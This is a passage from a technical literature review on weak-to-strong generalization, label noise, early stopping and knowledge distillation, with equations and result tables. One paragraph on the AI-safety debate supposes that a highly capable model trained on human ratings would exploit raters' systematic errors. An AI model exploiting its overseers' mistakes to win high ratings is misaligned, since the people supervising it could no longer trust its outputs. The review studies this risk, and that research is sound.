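Other work found a more complicated relationship between model size and noise. In *double descent*, test error first falls as models grow, then rises to a peak, then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated this in modern deep networks in 2019. Nakkiran's solo paper *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak at the size where models can barely fit their training set.

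Wrong labels make the peak worse. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent most prominent when they added label noise, and weaker when they stopped training early. A demonstration in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) uses 15% wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and up to 4,000 *epochs* (passes through the training data). *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that label noise also moves the peak to larger models, perhaps because a model needs more capacity to fit labels that follow no pattern.

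Past the peak, many different settings of the weights fit the training data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains the second fall in error by noting that larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, meaning simpler than their parameter count suggests. So as a model grows, fitting more noise makes it less accurate up to a point, but a still larger model can fit all of the noise and be more accurate.

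This may not matter much for language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how these models scale, possibly because of early stopping. However, larger language models can memorize a larger portion of their data before they overfit, according to a 2022 result listed in the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024).

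Part of this literature supports the common summary that larger models fit noise more readily, though the extra fitting often does no harm. However, these experiments mostly used errors that a network has to learn one example at a time.

### Overfitting within a single pass

In the reward-modeling experiments of Burns and colleagues, the student saw each comparison only once. When supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy against ground truth typically rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before training ended. The language tasks showed the same pattern.

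This decline happened because the student was learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes. It can't be the kind of memorization that Zhang and colleagues studied, because the student trained on each example only once and its accuracy fell on test examples it had not trained on.

More data makes wrong labels harder to memorize, but it makes a consistent pattern of errors easier to learn. Arpit and colleagues found that networks took longer to memorize larger datasets, and in experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, more data overcame the label noise. But if a supervisor prefers the longer of two responses whenever it is unsure, each additional example makes that preference easier to learn.

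The remedies may differ as well. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed the memorization of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Burns and colleagues tried stronger dropout on their student models and saw no significant improvement. One would expect this result if the students were not memorizing, but it is weak evidence because the trial was preliminary and they did not fully tune the method.

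The 2017 result on patterns and noise is a partial precedent for the overfitting seen in 2023. Accuracy rises and then falls in both cases, but in the earlier work the label errors were random, training ran for many epochs, and there was no supervisor model, so there was no gap between supervisor and student to vary. I have found no precedent for accuracy falling within a single epoch when that gap is large.

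### Larger students repeat fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors, the opposite of what one might expect if students much more capable than their supervisor overfit to its errors. They measured *agreement*, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Under naive finetuning, students often agreed with their supervisor noticeably more than that, so they were repeating some errors. But agreement fell as students grew in all three settings, and on the language tasks it fell most clearly on the examples that the supervisor got wrong.

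The two results are compatible because overfitting is a change in one student during training, while the agreement result compares finished students of different sizes. In an invented example, the supervisor is wrong on 40 of 100 test questions. A small student might repeat 36 of those errors throughout training, while a large one might repeat 22 at its best point and 28 by the end. The large student has overfitted but still repeats fewer errors than the small one.

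In the 2023 work, larger students fit the errors in the weak labels less, and those labels were not noise in the sense of the older experiments. The summary "larger models fit noise more readily" therefore does not describe the 2023 finding.

However, the language tasks have only two possible answers, so a student's rate of agreement with the supervisor on questions the supervisor gets wrong is the same as the student's error rate on those questions, whatever caused the errors. A larger model trained on ground truth would presumably also agree less with the supervisor's mistakes, because it is better at the task. Comparing each student with its strong ceiling on the same questions would help separate copied errors from ones the student would have made anyway. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least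 when finetuning data is limited. That may well be true, but larger students' greater skill at the task could account for part of the trend.

### Students that fail to copy their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues showed that a distilled student's predictions can differ greatly from its teacher's even when the student has the capacity to match them perfectly. In one experiment, teacher and student were both 56-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories. Adding more artificial images to the student's training set made it copy the teacher more closely but lowered its test accuracy.

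This is the older experiment closest to the argument that a student with unlimited data would copy its supervisor perfectly and gain nothing. But in other experiments by Stanton and colleagues, where the teacher was considerably more accurate than the student, closer copying went with higher accuracy.

The OpenAI team cites *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018), by Furlanello and colleagues, for the same difficulty, though the paper is better known for its accuracy gains. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (early 2023), Nagarajan and colleagues argued that certain systematic deviations from the teacher can be desirable. They noted that theories in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities do not explain how it could do better than the teacher.

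Later studies found that students copy their teachers incompletely, but differed on whether closer copying improves the student's performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied students with the same architecture as their teachers. Agreement was always below 100%, but students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation, including on small datasets. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and the student's performance.

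The distillation results are a partial precedent for the 2023 claim that larger students reproduce fewer errors. They show that students fail to copy their teacher even when they have more than enough capacity, but testing the claim also requires comparing students of different sizes on the same supervisor's errors. The experiments on massive noise did compare networks of different sizes, but no student could have predicted the errors from the image. I have found no earlier report of the trend with size.

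### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues suspected that the student's gain depends on how easily it can imitate the supervisor's errors, and tested this in three ways.

The simplest test used *linear probes*, which are linear classifiers that take a frozen model's internal activations as input. The team turned each item in a dataset of science questions into a long list of numbers. Weak supervisors could use only the first part of each list. The student could use the whole list, so it could copy a supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000.

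Students trained on these labels were barely more accurate than their supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The team then flipped correct labels at random until the labels were exactly as inaccurate as each supervisor's. Students trained on these were substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the team added random flips to a single supervisor's labels, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy. The student had averaged out the random errors and kept the predictable ones, much as the theory of self-distillation would suggest.

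The second test returned to finetuning and the language tasks. For each dataset, the team made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor, but put the errors in different places:

- on random examples;
- on the longest prompts, or on the shortest;
- on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident;
- on the examples where the strong ceiling model was most confidently correct.

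Both the resulting PGR and the course of training varied greatly between label sets. When the labels contained a real supervisor's errors, students often generalized well for a while and then began to overfit. They overfit much faster when the errors followed a very simple rule, falling on the longest prompts. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the last test, the team ended every prompt with the weak supervisor's label, stated as an opinion such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then imitate its supervisor by reading one word. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The uncertainty on the 0.046 average was 0.108, so it is indistinguishable from zero, though the confidence loss still helped on several individual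 tasks.

These tests match an older distinction between random label noise, such as random flips, and instance-dependent errors, such as those on the longest prompts. Burns and colleagues cite Frénay and Verleysen (2013) for the second term. The 2023 tests also show that "instance-dependent" is too broad a category, because it matters whether the particular student can learn the rule behind the errors. Errors on examples that confuse a strong model also depend on the example, but a student may find them much harder to predict than errors on long prompts.

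Rolnick and colleagues had already compared equally accurate labels with different errors. They fixed the ratio at 20 noisy labels for each clean one and changed only how the wrong labels were distributed, from an even spread to one in which a single wrong class was as common as the right one. Accuracy on MNIST hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one, and then it dropped. Errors that favored easily confused digits lowered accuracy slightly less than errors that favored digits at random. The experiment is a direct precedent for the general claim that equally accurate labels can lead to different results, but only a partial one for the narrower claim about errors that are easy to imitate, because the wrong labels never depended on the image.

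In *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), Jiang and colleagues noted that researchers had made controlled measurements only with synthetic noise and had not verified the findings in controlled tests on real noise. Their benchmark used wrong labels collected from the web, at set noise levels, and they trained networks of several architectures on both kinds of noise. A wrong label from the web is probably related to the picture, which makes it more like a weak supervisor's mistake than a random flip is. I count the design as a partial precedent because it compares types of error at known rates but does not control how easily a student can predict them.

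### Which errors a student inherits

Recent theory makes the idea of an error that a student can imitate precise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn to predict numbers, where the error is an average squared difference. The simplest student finds the closest function to its labels that it can represent, from a set of functions closed under adding and scaling. The supervisor's error $e$ then splits into a part $Pe$ that the student can represent and a part $Qe$ that it can't:

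$$\text{supervisor error}=\|Pe\|^2+\|Qe\|^2$$

$$\text{student error}=A+\|Pe\|^2$$

Here $A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student's error also includes all of the first part and none of the second. The student has lower error than its supervisor exactly when the second part is larger than $A$. If the student can represent the correct function, $A$ is zero, and the gain equals the misfit in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues.

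Li and Cai give an example of two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the larger component of the supervisors' error. This example is the theoretical counterpart of the 2023 tests with equally accurate labels.

They also show that unlabeled data can't always reveal which case applies. In another example, the supervisor's answers are the same in two possible worlds, and so are the student's, but the correct answers differ. Training on the weak labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Telling the two worlds apart would require some correct labels or some reliable knowledge of how the supervisor was trained.

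These results assume that the student's output depends linearly on its labels, so they don't cover ordinary finetuning of a whole network. The general idea has some empirical support. Li and Cai cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, for the finding that weak-to-strong gains depend on how well supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. So a student may learn more from a supervisor whose strengths differ from its own than from an equally accurate one with similar strengths.

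### Does robustness to random noise say anything about human error?

People concerned with AI safety have argued online over what these experiments imply for models trained on human ratings. Pessimists argued that because human raters make systematic errors, a model that predicts ratings as well as possible must predict those errors too, and that a very capable model trained to obtain high ratings would exploit them. Optimists replied that networks learn well from massively noisy labels, even when the noise favors particular wrong classes, so biased ratings might reduce performance somewhat without leading to disaster. They added that in the 2023 experiment, larger students kept doing better with the same supervisor.

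The pessimists answered that in the massive-noise experiments the correct label was always at least as common as any wrong one. If people mislabel 20% of ones as sevens, a network should learn to give "seven" a probability of about 20% when shown a one. Its top answer is still "one", so its measured accuracy hardly changes, even though it has learned the error. When the wrong label became as common as the right one, accuracy fell from near 90% to roughly 50%, by one critic's reading of the chart. By the same reasoning, a network should learn the wrong answer to questions that most raters get wrong.

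One objection is that this account predicts a slower decline in accuracy than was observed, since the correct label remained the most common across almost the whole range of noise. A shortage of data may explain the difference, because Rolnick and colleagues needed many more clean labels as the noise increased.

The dispute over the 2023 experiment turned on a rough calculation. One critic estimated from the published charts that a supervisor was right on 60% of questions, and that the student agreed with it on 90% of those and on 70% of the rest. The student would then be wrong on

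$$0.6\times 0.1+0.4\times 0.7=0.34$$

of all questions. The critic attributed 28 of those 34 percentage points to learning the supervisor's errors. Others objected that this assumes the student would otherwise have answered every one of those questions correctly. Hard questions are hard for both models, and two models trained on ground truth would share some errors as well.

I think the critics are right that the experiments on random noise reveal very little about cases where most labels are wrong in the same predictable way. But the calculation does not show that most of the student's errors were copied. The test with the weak label in the prompt is better evidence for their concern, because imitation was easy there and the gain disappeared. That test does not settle whether human errors will be as easy to imitate. Burns and colleagues thought they might be, because future models will probably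 train on large amounts of human text and become very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas nobody had trained their students to predict small models' mistakes before the experiment.

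## Experiments on when to stop training

When a student trains on faulty labels, its accuracy against ground truth can rise and then fall, so its final score depends partly on when training ends. *Early stopping* means ending training before the model has fully fitted its labels. The OpenAI team measured how much stopping at a better time would have raised their students' scores.

### Why the errors come later

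Stopping training early helps if a model learns what the correct labels have in common before it learns the wrong ones. Arpit and colleagues observed this order in 2017, and Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) that it occurs in a simple kind of network.

Their proof looks at the gap between the network's outputs and its training labels. Part of this gap is the distance to the correct labels, and the rest is the errors in the labels. As long as the outputs respond to small changes in the weights in a roughly fixed way, gradient descent closes the gap at a different speed in each of many directions. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the share of the gap left in direction $i$ is

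$$(1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^t$$

where $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly changes in the weights move the outputs in that direction. If $\eta\sigma_i^2$ is 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, then after 50 steps about 0.5% of the gap remains in the first and 95% in the second.

Similar examples mostly share a correct label, and a network can easily move its outputs on them together, so the correct labels lie mainly in the fast directions. To fit an isolated wrong label, the network has to produce different outputs for two nearly identical examples, which it learns to do slowly. There may be very few fast directions. When Li and colleagues examined a network on 10,000 images of airplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 directions had a $\sigma_i$ above a tenth of the largest.

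The theorem assumes that the examples form tight clusters and that all examples in a cluster have the same correct label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes are at least $\delta$ apart. Any examples may be mislabeled, as long as they make up at most a fraction $\delta/8$ of each cluster. The network has one hidden layer, which must be wide enough for the number of clusters and how distinct they are. Under these conditions, at some point early in training, the network very probably classifies every input near a cluster's center correctly, including the mislabeled training examples.

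In theory, an early-stopped network with two classes, at −1 and 1, can tolerate wrong labels on up to a quarter of the examples in each cluster. With ten evenly spaced classes, the limit is 2.8%. Real networks tolerated far more in experiments by Li and colleagues. After half the labels in MNIST were randomized, an early-stopped network still gave the correct label for nearly all of its training images.

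The theorem allows errors that aren't random, as long as correct labels are the majority in every cluster. A supervisor that misreads every sentence with a double negative violates this condition, because all the labels in that cluster are wrong. The theorem then gives no reason to expect stopping early to help.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved that even a linear classifier can learn from correct labels first and memorize wrong ones later. The proof assumes two clusters of data, some random labels, and almost as many features as examples. At the start of training, every example contributes about equally to the gradient, so the correctly labeled majority determines its direction. Once the classifier fits those examples, they contribute little. The wrongly labeled examples then dominate the gradient, and the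 classifier eventually memorizes them.

### Training longer without fitting the errors

Liu and colleagues used this result to design a loss that lets training continue. For each training example, they keep a running average $\mathbf{t}$ of the probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ that the model has predicted so far:

$$\mathbf{t}\leftarrow\beta\,\mathbf{t}+(1-\beta)\,\mathbf{p}$$

To the ordinary loss they add the average over all examples of

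$$\lambda\log\left(1-\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{t}\right)$$

This term shrinks as the current prediction approaches the running average. By the time the model would start to memorize, the average reflects its earlier predictions, which are often correct even where the label is wrong. The added term then counteracts the wrong label and keeps correctly labeled examples from losing their influence.

The method, *early-learning regularization*, improved test accuracy on every dataset in this selection:

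| Dataset and label errors | Ordinary loss | Early-learning regularization |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% randomized | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% randomized | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% noise that depends on the class | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% randomized | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% noise that depends on the class | 42.7% | 73.3% |
| Clothing1M, about 38.5% wrong | 69.1% | 72.9% |

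Clothing1M is the closest of these to the 2023 experiment. It contains a million product photographs from shopping websites, with labels derived from the surrounding text, so its label errors are real. The model had also been pretrained on ImageNet, just as the 2023 students had been pretrained on text. The gain on Clothing1M is 3.8 points, the smallest in the table. One dataset can't show whether the gain is smaller because of the kind of error, the pretraining or something else.

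### Choosing the moment without correct labels

The obvious way to decide when to stop training is to monitor the model's accuracy on a validation set with correct labels, but people who train on bad labels often have no such set. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2024) found that, in many typical settings, monitoring accuracy on a validation set with labels as noisy as the training labels gave nearly optimal results.

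If random flips make fewer than half the labels on yes-or-no questions wrong, a model's expected agreement with those labels rises and falls with its accuracy, so both peak at the same point in training. This follows from Angluin and Laird's calculation.

This fails when the student can predict the errors. In the earlier invented example, the large student repeats 22 of its supervisor's 40 errors at its best point and 28 by the end. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and the student also agrees with 54 of the supervisor's 60 correct answers at its best point and 56 by the end. Its accuracy then drops from 72% to 68%, but its agreement with the supervisor rises from 76% to 84%. Anyone using agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop would therefore train past the best point.

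Other methods do without a validation set. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) compared one such stopping rule with the common practice of setting aside some training images (here 6,000) and stopping when accuracy on them has not improved for five epochs. Models stopped by the new rule were about 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate, possibly because a small validation set gives an unreliable estimate, especially when some of its labels are wrong.

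Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, count how many training examples get a different prediction from one epoch to the next. This number falls while the network learns general patterns and rises when it starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them also changes its predictions on other examples. They stop training at the first low point in the number's moving average. In their experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image network, this point was close to the point of lowest test error. Soon afterwards, the network's predictions became unstable on more than half of the correctly labeled examples.

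This rule probably would not work for weak-to-strong training. It relies on wrong labels disrupting training, but a student might learn its supervisor's consistent errors without any disruption. The 2023 reward-modeling runs also lasted only one epoch, so there would be no earlier epoch to compare with.

### What a better stopping point was worth in 2023

Burns and colleagues compared their students with the same students stopped when their test accuracy against ground truth was highest. They say that this "cheats" and is not a valid method, because it uses ground-truth labels that the student is not supposed to have. The comparison shows how much accuracy the students lost by stopping at the wrong time.

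| Setting | Ground-truth stopping compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | End of training | About 5 points |
| Language tasks | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stopping on weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks, large gaps, naive finetuning | Stopping on weak labels | About 15 points |
| Language tasks, large gaps, confidence loss | Stopping on weak labels | About 5 points |

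The language baseline already stopped on weak labels, so the 10-point gain is the one to compare with the naive results for those tasks. The difference between the 15-point and 10-point gains suggests that stopping on weak labels added roughly 5 points. With a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 80%, 10 points of PGR would be 2 points of accuracy.

The measured gains from early stopping may be slightly too high. Burns and colleagues note that their evaluations are noisy, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. In reward modeling, the gains from early stopping and from extra unsupervised finetuning on the task's text added up, bringing PGR to a level competitive with the other settings.

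The remaining 10 points on language tasks contrast with the nearly optimal results that Toner obtained with noisy validation labels. Predictable supervisor errors would explain this, since a student that learns them can keep growing closer to the supervisor's labels while its accuracy falls. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the confidence loss reduced the penalty for stopping on weak labels from about 15 points to about 5, apparently by preventing some of the overfitting.

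Other ways of constraining the model did not help. The analysis by Li and colleagues suggests keeping the weights near their starting point, because fitting a wrong label next to a correct one requires a large change in the weights. Burns and colleagues tried limiting the changes to a simple (low-rank) form, and also tried stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, but saw no significant improvement from either. Averaging the student's weights over the course of training did not help either. In one test by Liu and colleagues, with 80% of the labels randomized, computing the running predictions from averaged weights had raised accuracy from 72.5% to 76.5%. The two uses of averaging differ, and the 2023 trials were preliminary, so this is only weak evidence that remedies for random noise fail on a supervisor's errors.

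### Training on the correct labels instead

Anyone who has correct labels for choosing a stopping point could train on them instead. In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu and colleagues made this objection to much of the research on weak labels, arguing that many methods owed their success to a clean validation set and that simply training on that set made better use of it.

The objection does not affect the main 2023 result, because none of the naive students used correct labels to decide when to stop. Burns and colleagues offer the ground-truth figures as a diagnosis, not as a method. The objection would apply to anyone who obtained correct labels to gain the extra 10 points, who would have to show that using the labels to decide when to stop beats training the student on them.

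Another experiment in the 2023 paper suggests that using a whole validation set of correct labels only to choose a stopping point is wasteful, at least for very capable students. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues gave models five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, without any finetuning. On many of the tasks, prompting the largest models this way was competitive with finetuning them on ground truth.

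A milder version of the objection applies to the improved methods, including the confidence loss. The team checked student models against ground truth many times while developing these methods, so correct labels influenced the design. To limit this, they tuned settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets, and they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

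### When stopping is necessary

Predictable errors can do harm even if the student never sees the same example twice. Suppose a student has an unlimited supply of fresh examples and learns two things from them: the correct function, at rate 1, and a habitual error of its supervisor, at rate 0.01. If its squared error starts at 1 and the supervisor's is 0.25, the student's error at time $t$ could be

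$$e^{-2t}+0.25\left(1-e^{-0.01t}\right)^2$$

At $t=5$ this is below 0.001, and at $t=500$ it is nearly 0.25. The student starts out almost perfect and ends up almost copying its supervisor, without memorizing any examples.

Medvedev and colleagues (2025) study networks with random, fixed hidden features in a setting with unlimited data. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) write in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that early stopping is essential in that setting because the student trains on the full distribution of weakly labeled examples. Burns and colleagues had likewise expected unlimited data to remove the student's advantage.

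Oh and colleagues found that stopping training early is sometimes unnecessary when data is limited. In their model, each example contains noise and two signals, each either easy or hard. The supervisor is a linear network that can learn only the easy signals, so it guesses on examples that have only hard ones. The student is a nonlinear network that can learn both kinds. It can learn the hard signals from examples that also contain an easy one, because the supervisor labels most of those correctly.

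They trained such a student on labels from a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy, and the outcome depended on the number of examples:

- With 75 examples, the student fitted all the weak labels and did about as well as its supervisor.
- With 2,000, it ended up more accurate than its supervisor without early stopping.
- With 20,000, it became nearly perfect early in training and then got worse as training went on.

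They proved that a good stopping point exists when data are plentiful, but they observed the later decline without proving it. Their explanation, similar to the one for linear classifiers, is that the wrong labels dominate the student's training once it fits the correct ones.

In these runs, more data made stopping more important. A test on altered images of digits gave the theory some support. The student scored 1.4 points lower than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points higher with 1,000, and only 0.7 points higher with 2,500. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so the exact shape of this trend is uncertain.

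Large networks may not need early stopping to protect against random label errors. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. A fifth of their 7,000 training images were automobiles, each with a random label of "cat" or "dog". Small or shallow networks got worse at the task as they memorized the automobiles. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy only after they had memorized every automobile, and their accuracy hardly declined afterwards. The pattern was the same when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead.

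From this they hypothesize that large, deep image networks with competitive accuracy gain nothing from early stopping, even when many labels are random. They also show mathematically that this is possible for *kernel methods*, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. One part of the similarity measure helps the model learn the general rule, and another lets it memorize individual labels. At a certain balance between the two, fitting every label gives lower test error than stopping at any earlier time. They leave open how a neural network might reach a similar balance.

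The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-18 runs of Yuan and colleagues, in which test error clearly rose after its low point. It also does not cover the 2023 students, whose supervisors made errors that a model could learn to predict. The effect of size even appears to be reversed, since larger image networks needed early stopping less, while in reward modeling students overfitted more when they were much larger than their supervisors.

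### What was already known about stopping

The 2023 finding that stopping training early can limit the damage from wrong labels has direct precedents. Arpit and colleagues had observed by 2017 that accuracy can rise and then fall during training, and Li and colleagues proved in 2019 that a network stopped at the right time can answer correctly even on its mislabeled training examples. The latest experiments suggest the benefit is less general than people had assumed.

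Like the 2017 result, the older work on stopping is at most a partial precedent for the decline within a single pass over the data. This part of the 2023 finding may be new, but there could be an earlier report in research on learning from data streams, where a model normally sees each example only once.

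## Experiments in which a student outdid the source of its labels

In most of the older experiments described so far, researchers took correct labels and corrupted some of them. Other teams trained a student model on labels from a formula, a set of rules or another model, and several reported before 2023 that the student became more accurate than the source of its labels.

A report that a student outdid the source of its labels means little if the student also trained on correct labels, because it may have learned everything useful from those. The student's access to correct labels therefore matters as much as the size of the gain.

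### A ranker that beat the formula it learned from

Search engines have long ranked documents with BM25, a formula that scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it. Rare words count for more, and the score is adjusted for the document's length. BM25 needs no training data, but it treats synonyms such as "car" and "automobile" as unrelated words.

Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision*, used BM25 as the only source of labels for a neural network. They took more than six million real queries from AOL's search logs, ran BM25 on each, and trained the network on the scores of the top 1,000 documents. They also tuned the network's settings on BM25's output. They used human judgments of relevance only to evaluate the network, on 250 queries for news articles and 200 for web pages.

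Their main measure was *mean average precision*. For each relevant document in a query's ranking, it takes the share of documents up to and including it that are relevant, then averages these shares. If the relevant documents are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75. The final score is the mean of these averages over all queries.

| Ranker | News articles | Web pages |
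|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.250 | 0.102 |
| Best student, trained on BM25 labels only | 0.284 | 0.139 |
| Same network, trained on human judgments only | 0.179 | 0.068 |
| Same network, trained on BM25 labels, then human judgments | 0.291 | 0.152 |

The best student scored 13% higher than BM25 on news articles and 36% higher on web pages. PGR isn't meaningful here because the network trained on human judgments, which would normally be the ceiling, did worse than BM25. There were far too few human judgments to train a network of that size.

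The team tried nine versions of the student, combining three training objectives with three ways of presenting the text, and seven of them scored below BM25 on both collections. Networks that received the same statistics as the BM25 formula overfitted and could not match it. Networks trained to reproduce BM25's exact scores also did worse than BM25. The two versions that beat BM25 learned both which of two documents should rank higher and their own numerical representations of words, called *embeddings*.

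The winning models represented each text as a weighted average of its word embeddings, which makes exact word counts hard to recover. So, like the SentenceBERT student of Lang and colleagues, they probably could not have copied their label source, BM25, exactly. But they learned part of its formula, because their learned word weights closely tracked how rare the words were.

At test time, the student only reordered the top 2,000 documents that BM25 had found, so it could correct BM25's ranking but not find a relevant document that BM25 had missed. The 2023 work does not have this limitation.

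### Models trained on hand-written rules

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) presented *Snorkel*, a system for the rule-based labeling described earlier. It estimates how reliable each rule is without using any correct labels. Across the applications they tested, it improved predictive performance by an average of 132% over earlier heuristic approaches and came within an average of 3.6% of the performance achieved with large hand-labeled training sets.

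The second comparison serves as a strong ceiling, which few of the older studies have. But the two averages can't be converted to a PGR, because they are averages of relative differences over several tasks. The 132% is also the gain of the whole system over older heuristics. Part of that gain may come from combining the rules well, before any student is involved, so the 132% doesn't measure how much the student improved on the labels it trained on.

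The supervision here comes from people who understand the task and write down part of what they know. The OpenAI team's long-term concern is with supervision by humans, and this setup is in some ways closer to that than supervision by a small language model is.

### Students with the same design as their teachers

*Born Again Neural Networks*, the 2018 paper by Furlanello and colleagues, is the usual reference for students that outperform a teacher of the same design. They trained DenseNets, a type of image network, on CIFAR-100, then trained new networks of the same design on the teachers' output probabilities. All four students beat their teachers, by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. On the easier CIFAR-10, where teachers were already above 93% accuracy, five of eight students did better than their teachers and three did slightly worse.

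The CIFAR-100 students that did best in this work trained only on the teacher's outputs, and all four did worse when the true labels were added. Burns and colleagues were therefore not quite accurate when they wrote in 2023 that the students had access to ground truth labels.

However, the description is nearly right in substance. The teacher and student trained on the same images, and Furlanello and colleagues note that teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training sets, so the teacher's top answer was the true label for almost every training image. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers split the training data in half to prevent this.

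In a test with language models, the teachers were far from fitting their training text perfectly, and students improved only when they trained on the true labels as well as the teacher's outputs. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that the teachers' imperfect fit may explain why the students needed the true labels.

They also tested weaker teachers directly. Four Wide-ResNets, image networks of an older type, each taught a DenseNet that scores 82.3% when it trains on the true labels. Taking that score as the ceiling gives the following values of PGR:

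| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-1 | 70.0% | 75.1% | 41% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 90% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 79.1% | 82.5% | 105% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 80.9% | 83.2% | 165% |

The smallest teacher had less than a fortieth of the student's parameters. With one student and four supervisors of different strength, the experiment resembles weak-to-strong generalization five years before the 2023 findings. It differs in that the teachers had seen the correct answers for the training images, and the paper does not specify whether these students also saw the true labels. A PGR above 100% can indicate that the correct answers reached the student. It means the student learned more from the teacher's outputs than from the true labels, which is far more plausible when those outputs contain the true labels plus some extra information.

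Furlanello and colleagues got their best results by averaging the predictions of several generations of students, but *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) later found that averaging networks trained independently from scratch worked better. That finding does not affect the gains of single students.

### Noisy Student

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019; Burns and colleagues cite the 2020 version) deliberately made the student larger than the teacher. The teacher was trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs and then labeled about 300 million others, of which 81 million different images remained after filtering. The student trained on these *pseudo-labels* together with the original correct labels. The best student reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.5% for a network of the same size trained only on the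 correct labels.

The team called this "knowledge expansion", in contrast to distillation into a smaller model. Their comparison of student sizes resembles the 2023 design:

| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student of equal size | Next larger student | Larger network on true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 77.9% | 79.5% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.0% | 80.7% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
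| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.7% | 84.0% |

In each row, the larger student beats the teacher by more than the smaller student does. But most of its lead comes from having a larger network and correct labels. The B0 teacher's larger student scored 2.2 points higher than the teacher, and the larger network would have scored 1.9 points higher without any teacher.

Xie and colleagues also trained networks only on pseudo-labeled images. These scored 4 to 5 points lower than the same networks trained on ImageNet's own labels. The B0 network, for instance, reached 72.6% instead of 77.3%. Without the correct labels, then, the student did worse than its supervisor. The team attributes this to the difference between the two image collections, since many of the pseudo-labeled images belong to none of ImageNet's categories. The result is therefore not a fair test of naive weak-to-strong training,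 but it does show that the student needed the correct labels to outdo its supervisor in this experiment.

The training also used noise to help the student surpass its teacher, whereas the 2023 students beat their supervisors without such help. A student that matched its teacher's probabilities exactly would have nothing left to learn from the pseudo-labels, so the team made matching harder. The teacher labeled clean images, while the student saw distorted versions and had random parts of its network switched off. With a B5 teacher at 84.0%, an equal-sized student reached 85.1% with this noise and 84.3% without it. Distorting the images rewards a student for giving the same answer to an image and its near neighbors, which is roughly the consistency that the theorem of Wei and colleagues requires.

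### Very bad teachers that still help

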